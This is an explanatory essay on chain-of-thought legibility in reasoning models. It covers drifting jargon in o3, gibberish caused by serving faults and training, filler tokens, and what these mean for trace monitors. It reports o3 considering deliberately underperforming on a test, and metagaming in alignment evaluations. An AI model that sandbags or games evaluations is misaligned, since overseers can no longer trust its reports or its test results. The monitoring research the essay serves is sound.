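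Even a good glossary doesn't make every trace understandable. Schoen and Nitishinskaya published examples in which o3 took a misaligned action, and they say its reason isn't directly interpretable from the trace. In some scenarios they couldn't tell whether the model thought it was in training or in an alignment test. A monitor that knows "watchers" means overseers can tell what the model was considering, but may still not know why it acted.

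### Why a glossary expires

The meanings of o3's terms changed within a single stretch of training, so a glossary written at the start would have been wrong by the end. An outcome-based reward does nothing to keep a word's meaning fixed.

Kou and colleagues measured how much a word's value as evidence can change. They used OLMo-3, an open model with public checkpoints from each stage of its training. For each problem, they wrote out some correct steps, made a copy with one arithmetic error, and checked whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences.

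| | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After | 73.7% | 25.4% |

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals, splits this change into two parts. Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve:

sensitivity = z(rate after an error) − z(rate after correct steps)

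criterion = −½ × [z(rate after an error) + z(rate after correct steps)]

Sensitivity rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so "wait" separated errors from correct steps better after the training. The criterion fell from 0.46 to 0.01, so the model also wrote "wait" more readily in general. If 1 step in 10 contains an error, the model would have written "wait" after about 226 of 1,000 steps before the training and 302 afterwards. A monitor that treats each "wait" as a fixed amount of doubt would report a third more doubt, although the number of errors was the same.

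Not every round of training does this. When Kou and colleagues ran the same test on versions of OLMo-3 that had learned from example traces before reinforcement learning, the criterion hardly moved in the smaller one (from −0.14 to −0.19) and shifted modestly in the larger one. Some glossary entries may therefore survive retraining, but only rerunning the test on the new version can show which, and the test covers only arithmetic errors.

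A glossary may not transfer between sibling models either. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained three small base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on school mathematics problems. They trained each model five times with outcome-based reinforcement learning and five times with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. The siblings then read each other's traces. A reader saw part of a trace without the question and had to guess which answer the writer would give.

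For Llama and Gemma, siblings trained by reinforcement learning were worse at reading each other's reasoning than siblings trained by imitation, even though each set began from the same model and trained on the same problems. The imitation-trained models may have been better readers partly because they were better at mathematics, but the gap remained when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. Each reinforcement learning run seems to have drifted in its own direction. The result was reversed for Qwen, whose reinforcement learning siblings were better at reading each other's reasoning than its imitation siblings were.

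Each glossary entry should record which checkpoint it came from and what test it passed. A developer that retrains a model could rerun the substitutions automatically and send the failures to a human reader. It would also have to search for words whose meanings began to change after the glossary was written. In one of the o3 tests, the rate of metagaming fell from 54.9% at the end of capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether the model stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down. The test would have shown a similar drop if the model had switched to terms that the grader didn't recognise.

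### Is drift the default?

How much of this work monitors will face depends on whether o3 is typical. In the comments on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, Schoen argues that outcome-based training makes words drift in meaning unless developers do something to prevent it. Schoen predicts something like hurried personal notes, which stay roughly in English but become unreadable to anyone but their writer, rather than an alien language. Schoen attributes o3's repeated-word loops mostly to later safety training.

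Schoen's best evidence is that o3's terms changed before any safety training. DeepSeek's experience supports the same view, since its researchers had to take steps to make R1 more readable than R1-Zero. Schoen suspects that developers of models with tidy traces put pressure on those traces, directly or by accident. For example, a company might train a new model on the cleaned-up traces of an older one, or let a grader see the trace when it was supposed to see only the answer.

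nostalgebraist replies that o3 is the odd one out. Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and several other families all read much closer to ordinary English, and some of these models are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. If a simple training recipe were enough to produce o3's style, some other company should have stumbled into it. R1-Zero came about through roughly that recipe, and nostalgebraist recalls its traces as much more legible than o3's. An example in Sullivan and Koller also fits this picture. They quote a line in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", and its plain-English version, "Only owners can merge." This is irritating to read, but "land" is existing programmers' slang for merging code.

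1a3orn doubts that drift in meaning is likely but concedes that *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* doesn't argue against it. The essay argues instead against the idea that models invent a denser language to save tokens. DeepSeek V3.2, for instance, shortens "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. A passage of its shorthand took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written in full. The model also occasionally writes a wrong Chinese character that sounds the same as the right one, a typical mistake for a person using a phonetic keyboard, so it is probably imitating human notes.

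In the comments, 1a3orn makes two further objections. The first is that OpenAI probably trained the GPT-5 models partly on o3's traces, so GPT-5's odd words are inherited and shouldn't count as a second case of drift. This is a guess about OpenAI's methods, but it is plausible because METR's published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain the same words, such as "marinade" and "illusions". The second is that using "watchers" to mean a grader only slightly extends an ordinary word and falls well short of a new language. Schoen replies that nobody is claiming a new language and that several terms changed their meaning during training.

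Another commenter cites a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a sign that things haven't improved. In Apollo's tests, 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. But Apollo says that these words often made sense in context, so they are examples of language switching and only weak evidence about words with private meanings.

1a3orn at first suspected that published examples of o3's strangeness were something like the worst 1 in 1,000. After seeing the figures for "overshadow" and "Redwood", 1a3orn conceded that the odd words were very common, but still noted that most of the published examples came from alignment tests.

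The hardest objection for Schoen is that no model's traces could count against Schoen's view. nostalgebraist points out that an illegible model counts as support, while a legible one is assumed to have had countermeasures that outsiders can't see. Schoen has used R1 both ways, first as an example of illegible reasoning and then, when nostalgebraist called it readable, as a model that DeepSeek had deliberately cleaned up. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* scores R1-Zero at 4.59 and R1 at 4.30, where higher means less legible, so if the scores are right, DeepSeek's clean-up achieved little. But nostalgebraist doubts the R1 score. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* explains that the original result depended on which company was running the model, and that a new run with a different provider gave far more readable traces.

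Pressure on traces does not necessarily make them readable, either. OpenAI trained o3 on example traces during safety training, which led to more loops and surprised both Schoen and nostalgebraist. Schoen answers that nostalgebraist is confusing two kinds of pressure, learning from example traces and being rewarded based on a score of the trace. The distinction is fair, and it means that "countermeasures" covers several different things, so anyone who uses them as an explanation has to specify which one they mean.

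The objection about hidden countermeasures applies to comparisons between companies, but not to the comparison of o3 with its own earlier checkpoints, because o3's vocabulary shifted while its developer was training it only for capabilities. So outcome-based training of a frontier model can produce drifted jargon. Only one model family is well documented, though, so nobody can say how often this happens.

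### Evidence that could decide it

Two papers from October 2026 make the question more precise. Sullivan and Koller prove that outcome-based reinforcement learning sets no limit on how far a model's language can drift, while supervised fine-tuning does. They also stress that the lack of a limit doesn't by itself cause drift. In their experiment, other models found Llama's and Gemma's traces harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, but found Qwen's about equally easy to follow after either. They attribute this to the task being new to Llama and Gemma, which gave almost no correct answers before training, whereas Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop writing after its answer.

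If this is right, models usually drift on tasks they have to learn from scratch and rarely on tasks they can nearly do already. That would help explain why researchers who try different models get such different impressions. But the evidence is thin. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and their drift was mild compared with o3's. Only one of the three, Qwen, already knew the task, so something else about Qwen could explain the difference. Training the same model on an easy task and a hard one would separate the two explanations.

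Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach, and they conclude that readable traces may cost performance. This depends on how they define drift, which is the divergence between the text people would write and the text the model writes, final answers included. Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time, and a model words its reasoning for each answer exactly as they would but gets the question wrong only once in 1,000 tries. Its drift is already 0.37:

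0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.999) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.001) = 0.37

When the model gives one wrong answer in a million tries, the divergence rises to 1.06, and it keeps growing as the model improves, even though every trace is in plain English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model's reasoning sounds human but it correctly answers problems people usually get wrong, its words must have changed their meaning. But a model could also write better reasoning in ordinary words, so the theorem doesn't show that capable models must become hard to read.

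Kou and colleagues provide some support for 1a3orn's view that the style of a trace comes mainly from mid-training, the stage between general pretraining and reinforcement learning. They looked at 18 reinforcement learning runs whose starting models didn't write "wait". In 17 of them the word stayed almost absent, while accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across all 18. But 13 of 14 models trained on example traces started using it. In OLMo-3, use of the word rose during mid-training from 0.04 to 4.03 times per 1,000 tokens.

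The effect of reinforcement learning on the word's frequency depended on the training recipe. The public OLMo-3 run multiplied the rate, but it fell slightly when Kou and colleagues trained the same starting model with their own version of reinforcement learning. In another experiment, they taught a model to write "wait", and 400 steps of reinforcement learning removed it completely. These results don't rule out drift in meaning, because reinforcement learning can give a new sense to a word that came from the training data. o3's "scoreboard" and "Redwood", for example, were already English words. But such large variation between recipes fits nostalgebraist's expectation that the details of training matter more than any general tendency.

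Researchers could test Schoen's view by training several copies of one model, all from the same readable checkpoint, on hard, unfamiliar tasks. Some copies would get a reward for correct answers only, and others would also get a specified countermeasure. The researchers would define in advance what counts as a changed meaning and have people judge it without knowing which copy a trace came from. If Schoen is right, meanings should drift in most of the answer-only copies and drift less in the copies with a countermeasure. If the answer-only copies stayed readable through long training, his view would be wrong for those conditions, because no hidden countermeasure could explain the result. Repeating the experiment from different checkpoints would show how much drift depends on where a model begins. Researchers could already run a small version with open models such as OLMo-3, but the largest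 models in either paper have 32 billion parameters, and drift may depend on training at o3's scale.

Developers could settle part of the question sooner by disclosing what they did to the traces of models they have already released. Commenters on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* say that Anthropic stopped directly rewarding its models for the content of their traces from Claude 4.5 onwards. If so, those models' readable traces would be strong evidence against Schoen. But Anthropic also trained the models on traces from earlier ones, and for several recent models it accidentally showed the grader the reasoning in some training episodes. Neither side can cite those traces as evidence without knowing how many episodes this affected or how the grader used the text.

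## Where does gibberish in a trace come from?

A glossary can't help with meaningless words, like "velvet" in the egg sum, so it saves time to ask first how they got there. Some gibberish comes from software that runs the model incorrectly, which has already spoiled part of a published study. Some comes from reinforcement learning and some, apparently, from later fine-tuning.

### Faults in running the model

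A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights, which a host (the company that runs the model) loads onto its machines to generate text. The host's serving software computes a probability for every token that could come next, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the software computes the probabilities incorrectly, the text can contain nonsense even though the weights are sound.

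Wrong settings can have the same effect. One setting, temperature, changes the probabilities before the software picks:

new probability ∝ old probability^(1 / temperature)

Suppose one sensible token has almost all the probability, and 100,000 senseless tokens have one chance in a billion each. At a temperature of 1, the software picks a senseless token 0.01% of the time. At 1.3 it does so 1.2% of the time, and at 1.5 about 9% of the time, or about 90 times in a trace of 1,000 tokens. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability such as 95%. A 95% limit removes every senseless token at the two lower temperatures. At 1.5 it keeps some of them, because the sensible token has only 91% of the probability.

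*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports an illegibility score of 4.30 for R1's traces on GPQA questions. The paper's author, who posts on LessWrong as Jozdien, sent his requests through OpenRouter, which forwards them to various hosts. One host, Targon, answered all the requests in the R1 test.

nostalgebraist had read many R1 traces and found them fluent even on hard questions, so the published examples looked wrong. One of them, from a chemistry question, includes the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". nostalgebraist calls this "token soup" and had seen it before from badly configured hosts, in final answers as well as in traces.

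To check, nostalgebraist reran Jozdien's code on a different host, Novita, and changed nothing else. R1 answered the same 100 questions three times each, and GPT-4o again scored the traces.

| | Targon (original run) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 60 | 0 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
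| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No Novita trace scored above 5, and only three scored 5. The grader noted mild problems in those three, such as repetitive explanations and difficult chemical notation.

DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so nostalgebraist had no official version to compare with. But R1 did better on Novita, which suggests that Novita was not the host at fault, since a serving fault is more likely to make a model worse than better. The gain in fully correct answers is small, about 12 in 300, and could be chance, but the fall in incorrect answers is about three times as large.

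The gap was wider on the questions where Targon's original traces had been least readable, with an average score of 7 or more. On these, 78% of Targon's answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of Novita's. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because it picks out questions on which Targon happened to do badly, and a second Targon run might have done better on them too. The comparison over all 100 questions doesn't have this problem.

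Jozdien had tried to avoid bad hosts, but he relied on a misleading label. Some hosts quantise a model, storing its weights with less precision to save memory. He remembered getting readable traces mainly from hosts marked as quantised, so he filtered those out, assuming that the others ran the model more faithfully. As far as nostalgebraist can tell, Targon and Novita used the same 8-bit precision, so quantisation alone can't explain the difference between them. The re-run doesn't show what Targon got wrong.

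Jozdien replied that the re-run was "pretty convincing". He accepted that bad serving had contaminated his results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He said he should have tested the model's capabilities on each host instead of trusting the labels. He also mentioned feedback that the grader had scored some traces too high when they were merely hard to follow, though he thought this was a smaller problem.

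He still defends the paper's evidence that models get some use out of illegible text, and he thinks, without much confidence, that its results for Qwen models depend less on the host. He also argues that the lower accuracy on Targon in the re-run doesn't show that the gibberish was useless, because garbled reasoning could be worse than clean reasoning and still be better than none. In one of his experiments, with 100 traces for each of 100 questions, clearer traces were hardly more likely to be correct overall, though they did noticeably better or worse on many individual questions.

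nostalgebraist agrees with the objection, and claims only that the gibberish didn't help R1 beyond what it could have achieved with readable traces. nostalgebraist also suspects that Targon's gibberish did nothing for R1, but calls this a hunch. Whether meaningless tokens can help a model compute is a separate question, and this re-run didn't test it.

The R1 score is therefore poor evidence that training makes models write gibberish. DeepSeek's complaint that R1-Zero's traces were unreadable is still valid, because its researchers saw those traces while training the model.

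### When the developer runs the model

Developers can make mistakes when serving their own models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed on some of its servers on 25 August 2025. The misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. Claude then put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or made obvious syntax errors in code. A user might have seen "สวัสดี", Thai for "hello", in the middle of an English response. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

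A monitor that checks only a trace's script would label that greeting as language switching. A translator would correctly return "hello", and an overseer might then wonder why the model had greeted someone halfway through a calculation. The model produced the word for no reason, so neither translating nor interpreting it could explain why it was there.

On 25 and 26 August Anthropic also deployed new code for picking tokens, which exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions. The fault sometimes excluded the most likely token. It appeared or disappeared depending on what the machine had computed just before and whether engineers had debugging tools on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A single clean re-run therefore doesn't rule out a serving fault.

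Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A benchmark that scores only final answers doesn't penalize a stray Thai word in a response if the final answer is correct. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

Similar faults can get into a model's training. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the attempts while another adjusts the weights, and the two may compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. *LongCat-Next* (2026), the technical report on a multimodal model, reports that a severe mismatch on a single token often made a whole sequence collapse. The generating program might give that token a probability above 0.4 while the training program gave it only 0.01, even though the difference for the other tokens in the sequence averaged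 around 0.001. Averaging over the sequence would hide the bad token, so the researchers filtered on each token's difference instead.

*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains why some models are especially prone to such mismatches. In a mixture-of-experts model like ZAYA1-8B, each token passes through only part of the network, called an expert. A tiny rounding difference can send the token to another expert and change the result abruptly. To prevent this, the developers recorded which expert handled each token when the model wrote the text, and used the same expert during training. They had noticed the mismatch mainly because learning was slow or unstable, so a training fault of this kind doesn't necessarily produce visible gibberish.

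### Gibberish that training rewards

Reinforcement learning can also produce gibberish when all the software works, because an outcome-based reward doesn't penalize stray words. If the reasoning contributes little to the answer, the reward doesn't keep the reasoning coherent.

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity model with 8 billion parameters that tended to write very long traces full of gibberish and repeated words on tasks where it was weak. The developers blamed a reward that checked only the final answer, and added a penalty for traces that were missing, very short or repetitive. Such a penalty would catch repeated words more easily than a string of different random words.

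*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model whose traces became incoherent partway through reinforcement learning. The model then stopped reasoning altogether but kept earning rewards for its format and final answer. Versions that had first learned from example traces didn't do this. Two of those versions reached about 71% accuracy, although one kept coherent traces and the other's traces got shorter and shorter. The written reasoning doesn't seem to have mattered much for this task, which would explain why it decayed during training.

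In January 2026, a group of AI safety researchers published experiments in which they tried to make models reason illegibly. They wanted to create a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a known fault so that others can study it. They took two small models distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and trained them further with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The model usually made five attempts at each problem, and training favoured the better ones, much as in DeepSeek's method.

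**High temperature.** The most effective method was to sample the smaller model's attempts at a temperature of 1.5 and add a bonus for unpredictability to its reward. The bonus was 0.005 times the entropy of the model's token choices, summed over the response. Suppose the entropy averages 1 per token, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely tokens. A 200-token response then earns a bonus of 200 × 1 × 0.005 = 1, which equals the reward for a correct answer if that reward is also 1.

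On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, several runs with these settings produced many odd tokens while accuracy held steady or rose. The researchers saw little or no gibberish without the bonus or at a temperature of 1.3. But when they trained on a larger set of problems, gibberish appeared at a temperature of 1.5 even without the bonus, and they don't know why. After that longer training, the model wrote some gibberish even when they lowered the temperature to 1, so the tendency was now partly in the weights.

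Rewarding randomness has this effect because the reward is the same whether an unlikely word is useful or not. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that standard training suppresses rare but useful words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which can start a new line of reasoning. But increasing randomness indiscriminately also brings in words unrelated to the problem, such as "cost" and "fine".

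**Length targets.** The January researchers also tried to make the 7-billion-parameter model compress its reasoning, in the hope of getting shorthand that was unreadable but worked. They set a target length and took away reward for every token above or below it:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.002 × |target − length|

With a target of 10 tokens, the model learned to use about 270 and got 86.5% of the answers right. A correct answer of about 270 tokens earns a reward of 1 − 0.52 = 0.48, while a wrong guess of exactly 10 tokens earns nothing, so the model got more reward by continuing to reason. With a target of 500 tokens, it scored 88.8% and sometimes invented a second problem to reach the target length.

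With longer training, the model matched the target length more closely but became less accurate. After about 30,000 problems with a target of 50 tokens, it mostly wrote exactly 50 tokens and no longer did useful work in them. A gentler version of the training lowered the target gradually and didn't penalise small misses. Responses shrank to about 180 tokens and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the text stayed generally legible. The researchers found no good example of compressed reasoning that was both illegible and useful.

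A commenter on the experiments reported a different result with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on a forecasting task that was too hard for it. Its traces kept getting shorter, so the commenter penalised it for straying from a target length. The traces were normal with a target of about 600 tokens and plenty of leeway, strange at 1,000, and complete nonsense at 1,600. Higher temperatures made this worse. The commenter had deleted the logs and was working from memory, but a plausible explanation is that the model padded its traces with nonsense to reach the target length.

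The researchers also reversed the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, so the model got more reward for text that its starting version was unlikely to write. It usually solved the problem in ordinary language and then added a long string of random or repeated tokens, in one case hundreds of punctuation marks.

The tail is an easy way to get this reward because junk after the last reasoning step is very unlikely to spoil the answer, while rewording a step could. At a low temperature of 0.3, models often stayed fully legible despite the same incentive, probably because they rarely sampled odd tokens that training could reinforce.

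### Did the small models use the odd tokens?

The researchers judged that the gibberish didn't contribute to the reasoning. In the high-temperature traces, every step needed for the answer was still in plain language, with gibberish in between. Odd tokens sometimes replaced a name or an opening phrase, but the calculation never depended on them. The same few tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", turned up in separate training runs. When the researchers asked the model what a strange token meant, it described similar tokens instead of the one it had just written.

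The plain-language steps are the strongest of these reasons. If a reader can follow the whole solution without the odd tokens, the model could have solved the problem without them too. The failed explanations are weaker evidence, because a model may use a token it can't explain. The researchers did not measure the effect of removing the gibberish. They suggest training one copy of the original model on the full traces and another on cleaned-up ones, then comparing their accuracy. It would be simpler to delete the gibberish from a trace and let the same model continue, but a model trained to produce gibberish could become less accurate just because the cleaned trace is unfamiliar.

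The results show that training can fill a trace with noise while leaving the reasoning readable. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, because school mathematics puts little pressure on a model to develop a new way of reasoning, and a temperature of 1.5 is unrealistic. The researchers think larger models could also ignore junk, since this small one learned to so quickly. They also accept that a model might start to use the odd tokens after longer training. Another commenter expects this to happen by default, because if a token is in the trace anyway, using it occasionally is better than never using it. If so, the same model could write noise early in training and something closer to drifted jargon later, so a test at one checkpoint wouldn't settle which of them the next checkpoint produces.

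### Loops in o3

Gibberish can also get worse after the main reinforcement learning ends. The released version of OpenAI's o3 sometimes gets stuck in a loop. One published trace contains the same 14-word phrase 14 times before the model moves on. Other loops repeat a few words, such as "disclaim" and "illusions".

Schoen at first attributed these loops to the reinforcement learning that improved o3's capabilities, but now attributes them mostly to safety training, after seeing that traces from versions of the model before that training lacked the extreme repetition. The safety training included fine-tuning on example traces, which followed a method called deliberative alignment that teaches a model to reason about its safety rules before answering.

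Schoen's account is a researcher's statement in a LessWrong discussion, not a published measurement, but others can check part of it because Schoen and Nitishinskaya have released full traces from the earlier version. In one trace, the model considers whether to do badly on a test on purpose and writes "But overshadow parted illusions: The typical model (ChatGPT) is high performance". It then argues that a model answering honestly would score too high and fail. The odd words therefore already appeared before the safety training, but in this passage they occur only once, and the argument continues after them.

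It is less certain that the fine-tuning itself was the cause. When another forum user asked whether a bug or a bad starting point might be responsible, Schoen replied that the evidence doesn't show that such fine-tuning has to affect legibility. Comparing a model before and after a stage of training can't show which part of that stage caused a change. To test the fine-tuning separately, a developer could apply only the fine-tuning on example traces to the earlier version of o3 and count the loops.

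Schoen and nostalgebraist agree that the repetitions probably do nothing for the model. They disagree about the odd words outside the loops. Schoen thinks o3 gives some of these words its own meanings. Anyone compiling a glossary of o3's traces should therefore set the loops aside first, or the repeated words will dominate the counts.

### What to check before interpreting gibberish

An overseer who finds gibberish should first rerun the prompt on a deployment known to work properly, using the developer's recommended settings. For an open model, the developer's own service is the natural choice. If the gibberish disappears, the original host probably caused it, and there is nothing to interpret.

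A host's claim to run a model correctly needs checking. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes tests that the developers of the Kimi models released for this purpose. After they published K2 Thinking, an open reasoning model, users kept reporting odd benchmark scores. Many cases came from wrong temperature or top-p settings, but the developers also found widespread differences between their own service and those of other hosts.

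Their tests first check that a host enforces the right settings, and then compare its benchmark scores with official ones. The most relevant benchmark for monitors of reasoning traces is the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, because it makes the model write at length. Some faults in memory handling or quantisation appear only in long outputs, so a host could pass a test of short answers and still garble a trace of 10,000 tokens. The full set of tests takes about 15 hours on two large servers, which is practical for a research group but too slow to repeat for every suspicious trace.

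A single re-run can easily miss a faulty host. Targon garbled about one R1 trace in five badly enough to score 7 or more, so a host like that would return a cleaner trace about four times out of five. If the garbling were random, 20 runs in a row would all score below 7 only about 1% of the time (0.8^20), so running the prompt 20 times on each host gives a much better comparison.

The overseer should also look at the final answers. A serving fault affects the trace and the answer alike, so it should garble both, though a short answer can escape by chance. If a fault affects one token in 1,000, a 10,000-token trace will contain about ten bad tokens, but a 200-token answer will contain none 82% of the time. Across 20 such answers, the chance of finding no bad token falls to about 2%.

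Garbled answers don't prove that the host is at fault, because the small models trained at high temperature garbled their answers too. Only comparing hosts can distinguish a hosting fault from an effect of training. If the gibberish persists on a verified deployment, it comes from the weights, and it remains to be tested whether the model uses it. Someone with access to earlier checkpoints can also identify the training stage that introduced it.

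Closed models are harder to check because the developer may be the only host. Some are available on several platforms, though, so an overseer can compare outputs across them. Anthropic's misconfiguration in August 2025 affected its own service but not Claude on Amazon's or Google's platforms, so an overseer who saw a Thai greeting in an English response could have sent the same prompt through Amazon or Google.

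## Can meaningless tokens help a model compute?

Meaningless tokens, such as dots, can help many recent models compute, although the gain is usually small compared with the gain from written reasoning. A model computes at every token it reads, including dots, and can use the results when it reaches the answer. The dots themselves have no bearing on the problem, so a monitor that translates or interprets them will find nothing.

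### Columns and chains

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process each token in a column of layers. The token enters at the bottom, and each layer updates the column's numbers. A layer can also read what the layer below it computed in earlier columns. Results therefore move up through the layers and across to later columns. They can return to lower layers only through the text, when the model picks a token at the top of the last column and that token enters the next column at the bottom.

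If a model with 60 layers answers straight after the question, no chain of computation from question to answer is longer than 60 layers. Placing 100 fixed dots between the question and the answer adds 100 columns of 60 layers each, or 6,000 layers of extra computation, but the columns run in parallel. A result from layer 20 in the first dot's column can be used in later dots' columns only from layer 21 up. Every step of a chain moves up one layer, whichever column it moves to, so the longest chain is still 60 layers.

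If the model instead writes 100 tokens of working, 60 layers produce the first token, which then enters the bottom of the next column, where another 60 layers can build on it. After 100 tokens the chain can be 6,000 layers long, and the answer adds 60 more. The dots can't extend the chain like this because they are the same whatever the model has computed.

So dots should help most with work that the model can divide up. For example, separate columns can add 128 numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in seven rounds. But if the task is to halve a number when it is even, triple it and add one when it is odd, and repeat this 100 times, there is no obvious way to start step 50 before finishing step 49, so extra columns would not help.

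*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) gives a formal limit on what dots can add. Without written reasoning, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however large the problem gets. Dots make the circuit wider but not deeper, so the model stays within that class, while a long enough written trace can take it outside. Dots probably let a model solve more of the problems inside the class.

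### The first experiments

The first tests found little benefit from meaningless tokens. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced a commercial model's reasoning with dots and saw no improvement over answering immediately. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a post from the same year by Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, reports similar results for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. For example, Sachan had a model write "a b c d e" before solving a mathematics problem.

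Pfau and colleagues wanted to know whether transformers were unable to use dots or just hadn't learned to. They trained a very small model, with 4 layers and 34 million parameters, on two artificial tasks.

In the first, called 3SUM, the model gets a list of short digit strings and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three work, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. The task suits parallel columns because the pairs can be checked separately. A list of 12 strings contains 66 pairs, and the column at each dot can add one pair in one layer and check for a matching third string in the next. The final column then checks whether any of them found a match.

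The model learned the task on lists of six with or without dots. On lists of 12, it got every answer right with dots but only 66% without them, which is close to guessing, even though the version without dots trained five times as long.

In the second task, the model counted pairs that sum to zero, but the digits were disguised and the key came last, so the model couldn't work on the numbers while reading them. The filler was the list repeated with dots in between. The best of five runs reached 93.6% accuracy with this filler, 78.7% without it and 95.1% with written reasoning.

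The model needed special training to get these results. Half of its 3SUM examples showed the pair sums written out, with no sum depending on another. When Pfau and colleagues trained it only on examples with dots, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. They also tried examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as in ordinary reasoning. Eight of nine runs then failed to benefit from dots, and the ninth barely used them. Pfau and colleagues concluded that language models at the time were unlikely to benefit, but that later ones might. They expected adding whole numbers to be too simple to show a benefit in large models.

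### What has changed

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, reported that recent models do better at mathematics when filler follows the problem or when the problem is repeated, although nobody had trained them for this. In a follow-up for Redwood, both filler and repetition greatly improved the most capable models' performance on questions that require linking two or three facts. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that counting from 1 to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-fact questions from 18% to 34%.

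A repeated problem has meaning but adds no new information. It probably helps for the same reason as the repeated list in the second task, since the model processes the details again with the question already in context.

Brauer and colleagues found similar gains in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing. The table shows accuracy without and with filler.

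| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a recalled fact, such as Mozart's age at death | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Add two recalled facts, such as two atomic numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give one letter of a name that the model has to recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The prediction of Pfau and colleagues didn't hold on the first two tasks, which are whole-number additions, though these tasks also require the model to recall the numbers. Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet worked about equally well. On the first task, scrambled sequences did about 10 points worse. Filler placed before the question didn't help. This makes sense if the model works on the question in the filler columns, because a column can't read text that comes after it.

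The equations form a chain in which each value depends on the previous one, yet they showed the largest gain. This is consistent with the theory, because a chain of four steps fits easily into the 60 layers of either model. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see which values the model favoured at each layer. Without dots, the values appeared in sequence from lower to higher layers, in the column that produced the answer. With dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across many columns. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before it was written. The dots seem to give a single pass more room to compute rather than replace a written derivation, although this comparison covers only one task.

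The model also uses the results it stores at the dots. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions with different answers and copied these stored results from the first question into the second. The first question's answer then rose from 96th to 11th on the model's list of likely answers to the second, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer.

Not every model benefits. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and on four-digit multiplication, using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% in arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% in multiplication. GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B showed no significant gain on either. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points in arithmetic, but its interface doesn't let researchers insert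 the filler themselves, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that selection effects may have distorted the figure.

Whether filler helps also depends on its type. Counting didn't help Qwen3-235B with multiplication when the prompt included ten worked examples, but some other fillers did. A test with only one type of filler can therefore miss an ability the model has.

### Inert, workspace or habit

A meaningless token can play three roles. It may be inert, so that deleting it doesn't affect the answer. It may give the model space to compute, as the dots do for DeepSeek V3. Or it may help only because the model was trained on text that had something in that position.

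Caleb Biddulph, a writer on LessWrong, explains how such habits can form. Outcome-based training also reinforces stray text, so a pattern can spread just because it happened to accompany right answers. Other text may have helped early in training and become unnecessary once the model learned to reach the answer without it. Biddulph calls what remains "vestigial reasoning", by analogy with organs an animal no longer needs.

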